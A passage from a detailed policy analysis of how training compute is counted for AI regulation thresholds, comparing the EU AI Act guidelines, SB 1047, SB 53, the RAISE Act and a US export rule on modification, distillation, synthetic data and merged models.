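Small changes to the example would change the result. If A had done the extra training itself, or hired B to do it, A would have been the provider of a model above the threshold. If B had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, B would have become the provider of a model with a total of 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP. If B had not known A's figure and could not have estimated it, B's limit would have been 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so B would have become a provider without being able to tell whether its model had crossed 10^25 FLOP.

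The Commission has grounds to resist the plain reading. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Moving a model from below the legal threshold to above it could be such a change. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission could also designate the model. Still, a company that followed the published test would have little reason to think it had to notify anyone.

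A single modification can exploit this gap only within a narrow range. If a model was trained with less than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, adding just under a third more compute keeps the total below 10^25. The largest possible total is just under 1.33 × 10^25, reached by modifying a model that was just below the threshold.

Repeated modifications could add even more compute. Suppose two more unconnected companies train B's model in turn, each also using 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

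| Company | Model's total afterwards | One third of the model it received | All modifications so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modifier | 1.19 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Second modifier | 1.48 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Third modifier | 1.77 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^24 |

The guidelines don't say which model is the "original" in a chain like this. If it is the model each company received, the limit rises at every step and no modifier becomes a provider. If it is always A's model, the limit stays at 3 × 10^24, but each company is still below it. The result would change only if the Commission added the modifications together, in which case the second company would become a provider at a total of 5.8 × 10^24. The published test refers to "the modification" and doesn't provide for adding them together.

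Because the limit rises at every step, each company could multiply the total by almost four thirds. A model that started at 9 × 10^24 would reach about 2.1 × 10^25 after three companies and 9 × 10^25 after eight. Companies are unlikely to build a model this way by accident, since each step would be a very large training project, and companies that coordinated the steps might be acting on one another's behalf. The European Commission currently expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute, but thinks the number may grow.

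### The test that the Commission dropped

The European Commission had foreseen the case of company B in a draft it published for comment in April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. If the original model had no systemic risk, the draft would have added its compute to the modifier's. The modifier would have had systemic-risk duties if the sum exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute. The draft gave a good reason: nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, because it was below the threshold.

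Under that test, B would have been responsible for its model of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP and would have had to assess the model's risks before passing it on. The later companies in the chain could still have escaped responsibility, because each received a model that was already above 10^25 FLOP. For such models the draft set a different limit, a third of the threshold (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP), and each company used only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The final guidelines omit the test without explaining why.

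| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model probably general-purpose? | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| What does a modifier compare its compute with? | A third of the legal threshold | A third of the original model's compute |
| Does the original's compute plus the modifier's trigger systemic-risk duties? | Yes, above 10^25, if the original had no systemic risk and the modifier should know its figure | No separate test |
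| Does generating public synthetic data count? | No exemption | Exempt |
| Does training teachers and reward models count? | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| How accurate must the figure be? | Approximations within 5% are presumed valid | Within 30% |

Under the dropped test, if a model took 9.995 × 10^24 FLOP to train, anyone who fine-tuned it with another 10^22 and put the result on the market would have taken on the duties of a leading AI company, even if the fine-tuning had barely changed the model. The European Commission seems to have wanted to avoid such results. Its public explanation of the final guidelines emphasises that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that most companies can build on existing models without much regulatory burden. A combined test that exempted very small modifications could have achieved much the same, but the guidelines don't include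 one.

The final guidelines also dropped the draft's passage on purchased data. The draft allowed a developer to use "reasonable estimates", provided that it documented its method, if it could not calculate the compute behind another company's synthetic data or did not know how many samples the seller had rejected. For such data, the final text has only the general margin of 30% and a duty to document assumptions.

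### Revisions and enforcement in 2026

The European Commission doesn't appear to have changed the counting rules since July 2025. In April 2026 it was still describing the same treatment of synthetic data and the same one-third rule, while promising regular reviews. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, and none of them concerns training compute.

Officials have paid more attention to the threshold than to what counts toward it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing a report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Raising the threshold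 to 10^26 FLOP would only move the gap for modifiers to models that took between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train.

In late August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls them a sign of active enforcement. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither group covered how companies had counted their compute. The AI Office has otherwise relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission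 clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, so providers may have had to explain their compute figures in private.

### Upstream compute that the count still misses

The European Commission exempts all publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The exemption is broader than this reason requires, since it also covers datasets labeled with the model that produced them.

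The exemption even seems to cover data that a developer generates and publishes itself. That developer knows exactly how much compute it used, so the reason for the exemption doesn't apply. Having to share the data with competitors should discourage many companies from using the exemption this way, though perhaps not those that already release their models and data freely. The Commission could limit the exemption to data whose origin the developer doesn't know and cannot reasonably find out.

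Private data counts even if the buyer doesn't know how much compute went into it. Suppose a developer buys 3 trillion tokens and the seller says that a model with 400 billion active parameters wrote them. The data took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the seller kept every token the model generated, but 9.6 × 10^24 if it kept only a quarter. The buyer's estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of four, far outside the 30% margin, and the uncertainty would be greater if the seller didn't disclose the model's size. Opponents of the broad count argue that such compute cannot be measured at all. The Commission in effect accepts the provider's best judgement, so a provider near the threshold can choose a convenient assumption as long as it can defend it.

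The AI Office can examine that judgement using the technical documentation that providers must keep, which includes the compute they used. But providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless their model has systemic risk. A company that releases a free and open-source model and puts its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't have to keep the documents that would help the AI Office check that total.

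## The view that only compute that updates the model should count

Some researchers and companies would count little beyond the operations that set the model's weights. A broader count can include compute that a developer has to guess, such as the operations behind a dataset it bought. Under this narrower count, a developer could calculate most of the total from its own records, and regulators could compare developers' totals more easily.

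The most detailed version of this view comes from Erben and colleagues, whose study doesn't necessarily reflect the European Commission's position.

Two industry documents support parts of the narrow view. One is the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several leading AI developers. The other is Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025), a lobbying paper that doesn't carry the company's name. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister), *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), lists Microsoft's German subsidiary as the sender and the economy ministry as the recipient.

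### What industry asked for

The Frontier Model Forum would leave out compute spent on versions of a model that the developer discards, because information from those versions isn't explicitly part of the final model. It would also leave out calculations that chips repeat to save memory. The European Commission's guidelines later made similar exclusions. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If a company makes many variants of one large model, it would have to report only the best of them every six months or so.

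The brief doesn't cover synthetic data or distillation. Its reason for excluding discarded versions doesn't settle how to treat either one, because a model absorbs information from the synthetic text it trains on, but a discarded experiment leaves nothing in the final weights.

In its comments on the Commission's April 2025 draft, Microsoft asked that developers not have to track the compute behind synthetic data and that the systemic-risk threshold be 10^26 FLOP. It also opposed the test that would have added a base model's compute to a modifier's. The Commission dropped that test but made neither of the other changes.

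Microsoft argued that a developer modifying a model might be unable to learn how much compute trained the base model, because the EU's draft code of practice expected providers to disclose this only to authorities. It also warned that a developer just below the threshold might skip small safety improvements to avoid crossing it. Counting only compute that updates the model creates the same incentive, because safety training updates the model's weights. Erben and colleagues still oppose exempting safety training, because the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable.

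### The study's three rules

Under the study's inclusion rule, a developer counts the compute for any operation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates an input that depends on the current state of the model in training.

The narrow count, which includes only compute that updates the model's weights, covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the updates in reinforcement learning. It also covers another company's training if the resulting weights become part of the final model. It is therefore broader than a count of the developer's own final run.

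Under the question about the model's current state, some compute that changes no weights also counts. AlphaGo Zero's search for good moves, for example, counts because the resulting games were useful mainly to that program. The study would also count all the compute for both halves of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by training against the other.

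Under an averaging rule, the developer measures the total by making one estimate from the model's design and another from its chip records, then taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is within a factor of about 1.18 of the mean.

The study's annex, which offers model guidance for developers, specifies the harmonic mean instead. The choice of mean can matter near a threshold. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean puts the model above the EU's threshold.

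The last rule limits paperwork by letting a developer skip detailed tracking of minor operations if it certifies that together they use less than 20% of total training compute. The regulator can still ask for any of them and add them to the total. Erben and colleagues chose 20% by rounding up the factor of 1.18, reasoning that smaller amounts are within the measurement error.

A weakness in this reasoning is that leaving operations out always lowers the total, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it. If a developer tracks 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and leaves another 2 × 10^24 untracked, the real total is 1.05 × 10^25, and 19% of it is untracked. Erben and colleagues imply that such compute stays out of the total unless the regulator asks for it, and a regulator that sees only the tracked figure has little reason to ask.

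A small share of the compute can also have a large effect on what a model can do. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used roughly 20% of its compute for post-training, which puts it right at the study's limit. This problem is the main reason Erben and colleagues let the regulator ask for details of operations below 20%.

### Which inputs are specific to one model

Erben and colleagues apply the inclusion rule to the stage in which AllenAI trained Tülu 405B to prefer better answers. The prompts, answers and grades could all help train other models, so the compute used to produce them doesn't count. AllenAI also had to calculate the probability that the starting version of Tülu gave each answer. Those probabilities are useless for training any other model, so the compute used to calculate them does count.

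The calculation takes two operations per parameter for each token. For 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10^20 for updating the weights. Both are far smaller than the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model, so a developer could leave them untracked under the 20% rule. The whole stage raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

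Some of the answers came from Tülu's own starting version, and the study treats these as reusable too. But in reinforcement learning, it would count the compute a model uses to attempt tasks, because the attempts determine what the model trains on next. A stored answer may contain the same words as a live attempt and take the same compute to generate. The rule is also unclear about whether to count the compute when developers generate answers in large batches between rounds of training.

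The same uncertainty affects grading. Erben and colleagues would count the compute that a finished reward model uses to score live attempts, but leave out the compute another company's model used to grade Tülu's stored answers.

### The case for leaving out synthetic data

The study's best-known exclusion is for reusable synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to train the student model on the data, but not the compute used to train the teacher model or generate the text.

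Supporters of this view argue partly that nobody can reliably measure the other two kinds of compute. Developers discard very different shares of the text their models generate, and some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, which has 17 source models, draw on closed models whose compute is undisclosed. An auditor would have trouble even recognising synthetic text in a dataset, let alone identifying the model that produced it.

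Microsoft also argues that a company that generates synthetic data rarely uses the whole dataset in its final training mixture, and that isolating the compute for the part it does use is "technically infeasible".

Measurement aside, Erben and colleagues regard generating a dataset as a separate activity from training, much like collecting human writing. The dataset keeps its value after the training run, since its owner can store it, sell it or use it to train a different model. Regulators don't ask how much work went into a textbook before a model trains on it. Under this approach, two developers that train identical models on identical text report the same total compute, even if one bought the text and the other generated it.

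Equal treatment also removes any reason to buy data just to lower the compute total. The study describes better data from any source as an efficiency gain, similar to a better training method.

### How supporters of a broad count can reply

The argument about rejected answers shows that compute per answer varies, but a broad count needs only the total compute of the generation job, which a developer can take from its chip records as it would for a training run. This also weakens Microsoft's objection, because the European Commission's rule includes rejected samples. A developer therefore usually doesn't have to work out which operations produced the text it kept, though it does have to separate out failed experiments.

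Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's own phi-4 model shows that rough figures are possible. Generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, or 20% of the two combined. Phi-4 is an extreme case, so the share is probably lower for most models. But if other developers follow phi-4's approach, the study will leave out an amount of compute that is significant under its own 20% rule.

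Many datasets with unknown origins are too small to affect a threshold. Suppose a seller offers 150 million tokens of answers, the amount in the Tülu calculation, written by a closed model with a trillion active parameters. If the seller kept only one in every hundred tokens generated, generating all the text would have taken 2 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^10), or 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.3% of the EU's threshold, so even a very poor guess at the compute would do little harm. For a dataset of 3 trillion tokens, the same rejection rate would mean 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the study's objection is much stronger at that size.

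A broad count also treats bought and home-made data equally, but the narrow count is easier to apply. It records zero for both, whereas a broad count needs a compute figure for bought data, which is hard to get right.

The averaging rule could undo that advantage, because chip records include any other work that runs on the same chips during training. Suppose the developer of the earlier student model, whose training took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, used another 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same chips to generate text during training. The estimate from the model's design is 7.2 × 10^24, but the estimate from chip records is 1.68 × 10^25. Their geometric mean is about 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. If the developer had bought the text instead, both estimates would have been 7.2 × 10^24.

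The developer could avoid this by running the two jobs on separate chips, which Erben and colleagues mention as a costly solution. They also advise lawmakers not to exclude particular techniques from the count, because exclusions are hard to apply to chip records. That advice is hard to reconcile with their exclusion of synthetic data.

Treating better data as an efficiency gain raises a further problem. Erben and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold to account for such gains, but a lower threshold would apply to every developer, including those that use no synthetic data. Erben and colleagues also want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, whatever those models can do. For this purpose, leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data does little harm if leading developers all rely on such data to a similar extent. If some rely on it much more than others,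 the count could miss a model that belongs in the group.

An EU count that left out synthetic data would also conflict with Recital 111, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

### Soft labels and text from the same teacher

The study counts the compute used to produce soft labels, but not the compute used to write reusable text. The earlier example of a student with 100 billion active parameters and a teacher with 400 billion shows how much this difference matters. In each row below, the student trains on 12 trillion tokens, and the teacher uses 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to help it.

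| What the teacher supplies | Total under the study (FLOP) | Total under the Commission's guidelines (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels for all 12 trillion tokens | 1.68 × 10^25 | Probably 1.68 × 10^25 |
| 3 trillion tokens of private text, chosen from 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.68 × 10^25 |
| The same 3 trillion tokens, already public | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

Under the study's rules, a developer that obtains soft labels is well above the EU's threshold, while one that obtains text from the same teacher is below it. Soft labels carry more information per token, so the two students would differ, but the rules don't measure how much each one learned. Whether a developer has systemic-risk duties therefore depends on the form in which it bought the teacher's outputs.

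The gap favours training on a teacher model's text, which is the easiest kind of help to buy because an outside customer is more likely to have access to the model's text than to its internal outputs.

Erben and colleagues include soft labels in the count because they consider these labels closely tied to the training of one student. That is true if the student writes an answer and the teacher assigns probabilities to each token of it, since the labels depend on what the student wrote. In ordinary distillation, however, the teacher processes a fixed text, so its probabilities do not depend on the student, and a developer can store them and use them for several students.

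Ordinary soft labels therefore seem to fail the study's test. The annex even allows developers to exclude operations that they could perform at any time without changing the result, and producing labels for a fixed text meets that condition. Excluding those operations would lower the count for the student in the first row to 7.2 × 10^24. The annex also lists distillation among the problems still needing special consideration, so its answer may be provisional.

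A consistent rule could count the teacher's operations in both cases, as the European Commission roughly does for private data, or in neither. Counting them in neither case would be simpler, but it would leave out more than half of the compute in the first two rows.

### Models built from several trained models

The inclusion rule counts the training behind all the weights in the final model, so the study needs further rules for models with several ancestors. When merged models share a base, the study counts the base's training once and adds each specialist's own training. If a developer averages several saved versions from a single run, the study counts that run's compute once, because each version already includes the training of the one before.

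Some developers train separate models for text, images or sound and join them before release. In these cases, the study adds up the compute used to train each component, so a language model that took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and an image model that took 4 × 10^24 would together count as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The study counts only the compute of the largest constituent in what it calls bootstrapped models, which start from existing weights. Under this rule, a mixture of experts built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each has a total of 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. The EU's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so a model with exactly that total wouldn't trigger it.

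Erben and colleagues justify the rule by comparing a mixture of experts to an ensemble, a system that keeps several models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one. An ensemble mostly uses abilities its members already have, so they think it is unlikely to be dangerous if none of its members is. They suggest that a mixture of experts may work in much the same way, and that adding up all its compute would exaggerate its abilities.

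The result depends heavily on how the developer combines the models:

| Ten models of 10^25 FLOP with no shared base | What the study counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Average their weights | All ten | 10^26 |
| Join models for different kinds of data | All ten | 10^26 |
| Assemble them as a mixture of experts | Largest only | 10^25 |
| Keep them separate as an ensemble | Each model by itself | 10^25 each |

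Averaging produces a model the size of one constituent, while a mixture of experts can keep the separately trained parts of all of them. It would be odd to give the averaged model ten times the compute total. Morrison and colleagues' experiment supports this, since their assembled model scored far higher than their averaged one.

The difference also appears in smaller projects, such as the earlier example of a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and four specialists, each trained with another 1.5 × 10^24. If the developer averages the specialists, the study's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. If it assembles them as experts, the largest constituent has 7.5 × 10^24 and training the router adds little, so the count stays below the threshold.

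Even supporters of a narrow count disagree on this point. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting independently trained models as a single model "with all the resulting computation" if a developer combines them and then trains the result further. On the most natural reading, that would put the ten assembled models at 10^26 or slightly more.

The largest-constituent rule can leave out more compute as the number of constituents grows. With ten of equal size, it leaves out 90% of the training compute. Erben and colleagues concede the risk, but they had seen no evidence that developers would widely use this method to avoid thresholds, or that it saved compute. They chose the rule because it was practical, and they suggest that regulators reconsider it if developers start to exploit it.

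Regulators could instead apply the study's merging rule to mixtures of experts, counting any shared base once and adding all the later training. The total would sometimes overstate a model's abilities, because ten models that learned much of the same material are unlikely to be as capable together as one model trained with ten times the compute. In the EU, though, a provider could contest the result.

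## The view that coverage should follow a model's origins

Another group of proposals would decide whether a rule applies to a model partly by its lineage, meaning the record of which models and model-made data went into it. The broad and narrow counts both produce a single compute total for each model. Under a lineage rule, a student model with a low total can still be subject to the same requirements as the very large teacher model it was trained from.

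The most detailed proposals come from Pistillo and Villalobos. They wrote them for the EU's AI Act and the now revoked Executive Order 14110.

### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to ignore ordinary fine-tuning but catch retraining presented as fine-tuning. They would add fine-tuning compute to a model's total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether the fine-tuning takes place in one run or several.

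They derive the figure from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that relates training compute to test loss (a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen). They put the standard deviation of the loss in the underlying data at about 1%, so a fall of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that a model has really improved. Taking loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, they get:

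required compute ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies the exponent to the whole loss. In the Chinchilla law, the exponent describes only the loss above a floor, which compute can't remove because no model can predict text perfectly. If the floor made up four-fifths of a model's loss, a 2% fall in the total would be a 10% fall in the loss above it, which would take about twice the original compute.

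The 15% figure may also be too lenient, because the law describes extra pre-training, and later training can add far more ability per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved results on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. OpenAI's o1 probably gained its reasoning ability with less than a tenth of its base model's compute, too little to count under the 15% rule. The figure is best read as a convention for separating small projects from large ones.

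Their example of the rule is wrong. They write that with a 15% limit, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the US threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The original model would need at least 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a 15% addition to take it past 10^26. They may have confused the original model's training compute with the compute used for fine-tuning, since 15% of 10^26 is 1.5 × 10^25.

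The mistake affects their estimate of how many developers regulators would have to watch, but not their claim that the rule would spare small organisations. Fine-tuning must use at least 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to exceed 15% of the original compute and also bring the total above 10^26. That costs about $13 million at their assumed price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. Under the EU's lower threshold, the minimum is $1.3 million, which many more companies could afford.

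The rule would close most of the gap in the European Commission's one-third test. In the earlier example, company B's work was 32% of company A's original compute, so it would count and put the model above the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest a duty to notify the regulator once fine-tuning passes 15%, and B would be the natural company to do so. Because they add successive rounds together, companies in a chain couldn't each start again from zero, provided that later companies knew what earlier ones had done.

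### Students and enlarged models

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules for distillation and related techniques from reinforcement learning. A teacher rule would cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. A discount rule would lower the threshold about tenfold for any model made with these techniques, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Pistillo and Villalobos base the discount on the assumption that the techniques can save up to 90% of the compute.

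The remedies give different results for the students described earlier. The table uses the EU's figures.

| Student's own training | Teacher's training | Covered by the teacher rule (10^25)? | Covered by the discount rule (10^24)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.6 × 10^24 (half as many tokens) | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | No | Yes |

The second student stayed below 10^25 even when its soft labels were counted. Either remedy would cover it without anyone having to measure the labels.

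With a US threshold of 10^26, the teacher rule covers none of these students, because no teacher is large enough. The first student's own training, at 7.2 × 10^24, is below the discounted US threshold of 10^25, but counting the labels raises its total to 1.68 × 10^25, which is above it. Pistillo and Villalobos don't specify which total to use. Including the labels would penalise the same help twice, once in the count and again in the lower threshold.

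Proponents of this view would treat enlarged models similarly. The threshold for these models would fall to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, on the assumption that enlarging a model halves the compute needed. A more cautious version would use 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24, to allow for methods that save 76%. Either EU threshold would cover the enlarged model in the earlier example, which used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Either would also cover a model enlarged with 6 × 10^24 FLOP by a method that saves only 20%, although a conventional model of equal quality would need just 7.5 × 10^24 and would be exempt.

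### Derivatives in California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 came closer than any current US law to extending coverage from a model to the models derived from it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill as introduced had a threshold of 10^26 operations and no separate category for fine-tuned models. Legislators later added that category and changed it repeatedly.

One draft of California's SB 1047 made anyone who fine-tuned a model responsible for the result as a new model if the fine-tuning used at least a quarter of the original compute. Developers that let others fine-tune their models had to supply the information needed to apply this test. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by the blogger thezvi, paraphrases this as a duty to disclose the original compute. A June 2024 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead,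 and the final bill added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million.

A fixed line becomes stricter relative to the base model as base models grow. The table compares it with the relative tests, including the EU's one-third test as described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

| Test | Fine-tuning needed, base of 10^26 | Fine-tuning needed, base of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
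| Earlier SB 1047 draft, one quarter | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| European Commission, one third | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Final SB 1047, fixed | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied the line only when the starting model was already a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model past both limits became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties.

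Copies with smaller changes, or none, were "covered model derivatives". These included copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer remained responsible for derivatives and had to take reasonable care that they didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that the same principle applied in an earlier draft of the bill, so if someone started from a large Llama model, Meta would be responsible for the safety of the result.

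The clause on fine-tuned copies left a gap because it covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $100,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it was also combined with other software. Legislators probably didn't intend this, since cheap fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's safeguards. The original developer would still have had to describe how its tests dealt with the risks of later modification.

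The bill did not cover distillation. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative, and every derivative was a copy of a covered model. A student model that starts from random weights is neither a fine-tuned covered model nor a copy of one. Pistillo and Villalobos think the clause on other modifications could have included distillation, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the word "copy". The bill had no provision for bought data either.

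### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, defined two kinds of "frontier model." The first kind took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The second kind was made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, and counted only if the student model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

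Knowledge distillation was defined as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. The definition covered both soft labels and purchased text, so a developer couldn't change whether its model was covered by buying one instead of the other. It didn't cover reinforcement learning or a student as large as its teacher. Coverage also extended only one generation, because the teacher itself had to exceed 10^26 operations. A student that matched its teacher in programming but fell well short in other subjects would have been hard to classify.

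At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, the $5 million floor corresponds to about 5 × 10^24 operations. The student in the worked example would cost about $7.2 million, which is above the floor, but its teacher took only 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the teacher was not a frontier model and the clause does not apply. If the teacher had been trained on 50 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the clause would have applied.

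Even then, the student's developer might have had no duties. The Act applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled another company's model for $7.2 million would have had to train 14 such students to pass that threshold. A company that trained a $120 million teacher, kept it private and released only the student would already have qualified. The clause therefore worked well when a developer distilled its own unreleased teacher, but it did little about distillation from a competitor's model.

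The June text was weak on base weights because it calculated cost from the final training run alone. A company that further trained someone else's model was therefore outside the main definition unless its own final run cost more than $100 million.

### The developer's own compute in the current state laws

California took a different approach in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

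This closes a gap in SB 1047 for companies that build on their own models. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then trains it further with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

The result is different when a developer starts from someone else's model. SB 53 places duties on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to meet the threshold. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is probably a frontier model. But neither company has used 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer. California might argue that A's compute counts toward B's total, since the technical definition mentions the original training run, but the phrase "the person has used" suggests that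 only B's own compute counts.

This gap is wider than the EU's. Company B could add up to 10^26 operations to a model of any size without taking on duties, and a third company could then do the same. The legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier helps explain the choice.

New York has since adopted the same wording. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the new text omits the distillation clause. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* contains the codified definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers'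 models are not frontier developers.

Neither state law mentions distillation or synthetic data. A court might decide that compute used to generate data counts as compute used to train, because the list of what the total "shall include" isn't clearly exhaustive. Developers would then have to count the compute they use to generate their own data toward the total that makes them frontier developers, but not the compute behind data they buy, because the seller used it.

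| Law | Another company's base weights | Distillation from another company's model | Bought data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Caught if the base was already covered; the modifier has full duties only from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million | Not caught | Not caught |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 (replaced) | Not caught unless the modifier's final run costs over $100 million | Caught above $5 million, but duties only for developers that have spent over $100 million | Caught if it amounts to distillation, with the same limits |
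| SB 53, and RAISE Act as amended | Probably part of the model's total, but not of the modifier's own compute | Not caught | Not caught |

The state laws apply directly to unreleased teacher models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, whether or not it plans to release it. Developers with revenue above a set level must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Under these laws, the owner of Pistillo and Villalobos's "Incognito" model would have duties for the teacher but could release a student model below the compute threshold without publishing a transparency report for it.

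### Open models in the withdrawn export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control exports of model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

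Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the rule exempted models with published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. The second exemption would have widened whenever someone published a more powerful open model.

Private further training of open weights was the difficult case. A company could download the best open model, train it further and keep the new weights private. The new model would normally be stronger than the original, as well as unpublished, so neither exemption would obviously protect it. Whether it needed a licence would depend on how much of the earlier training counted. Distillation did not affect either exemption.

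The rule also based US jurisdiction on the origin of the chips used to train a model. Gibson Dunn explains that the United States claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips subject to its export controls. The compute count then determined whether a model needed a licence.

The Bureau later announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

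### How far coverage would spread

A lineage rule would risk covering a very large number of small models, such as the tens of thousands of modified versions of Llama. Under a teacher rule with no lower limit, a student of a model above the threshold would be subject to the same duties as its teacher, however small the student was. If that status also passed to the student's own students, and so on, most new models might eventually be covered.

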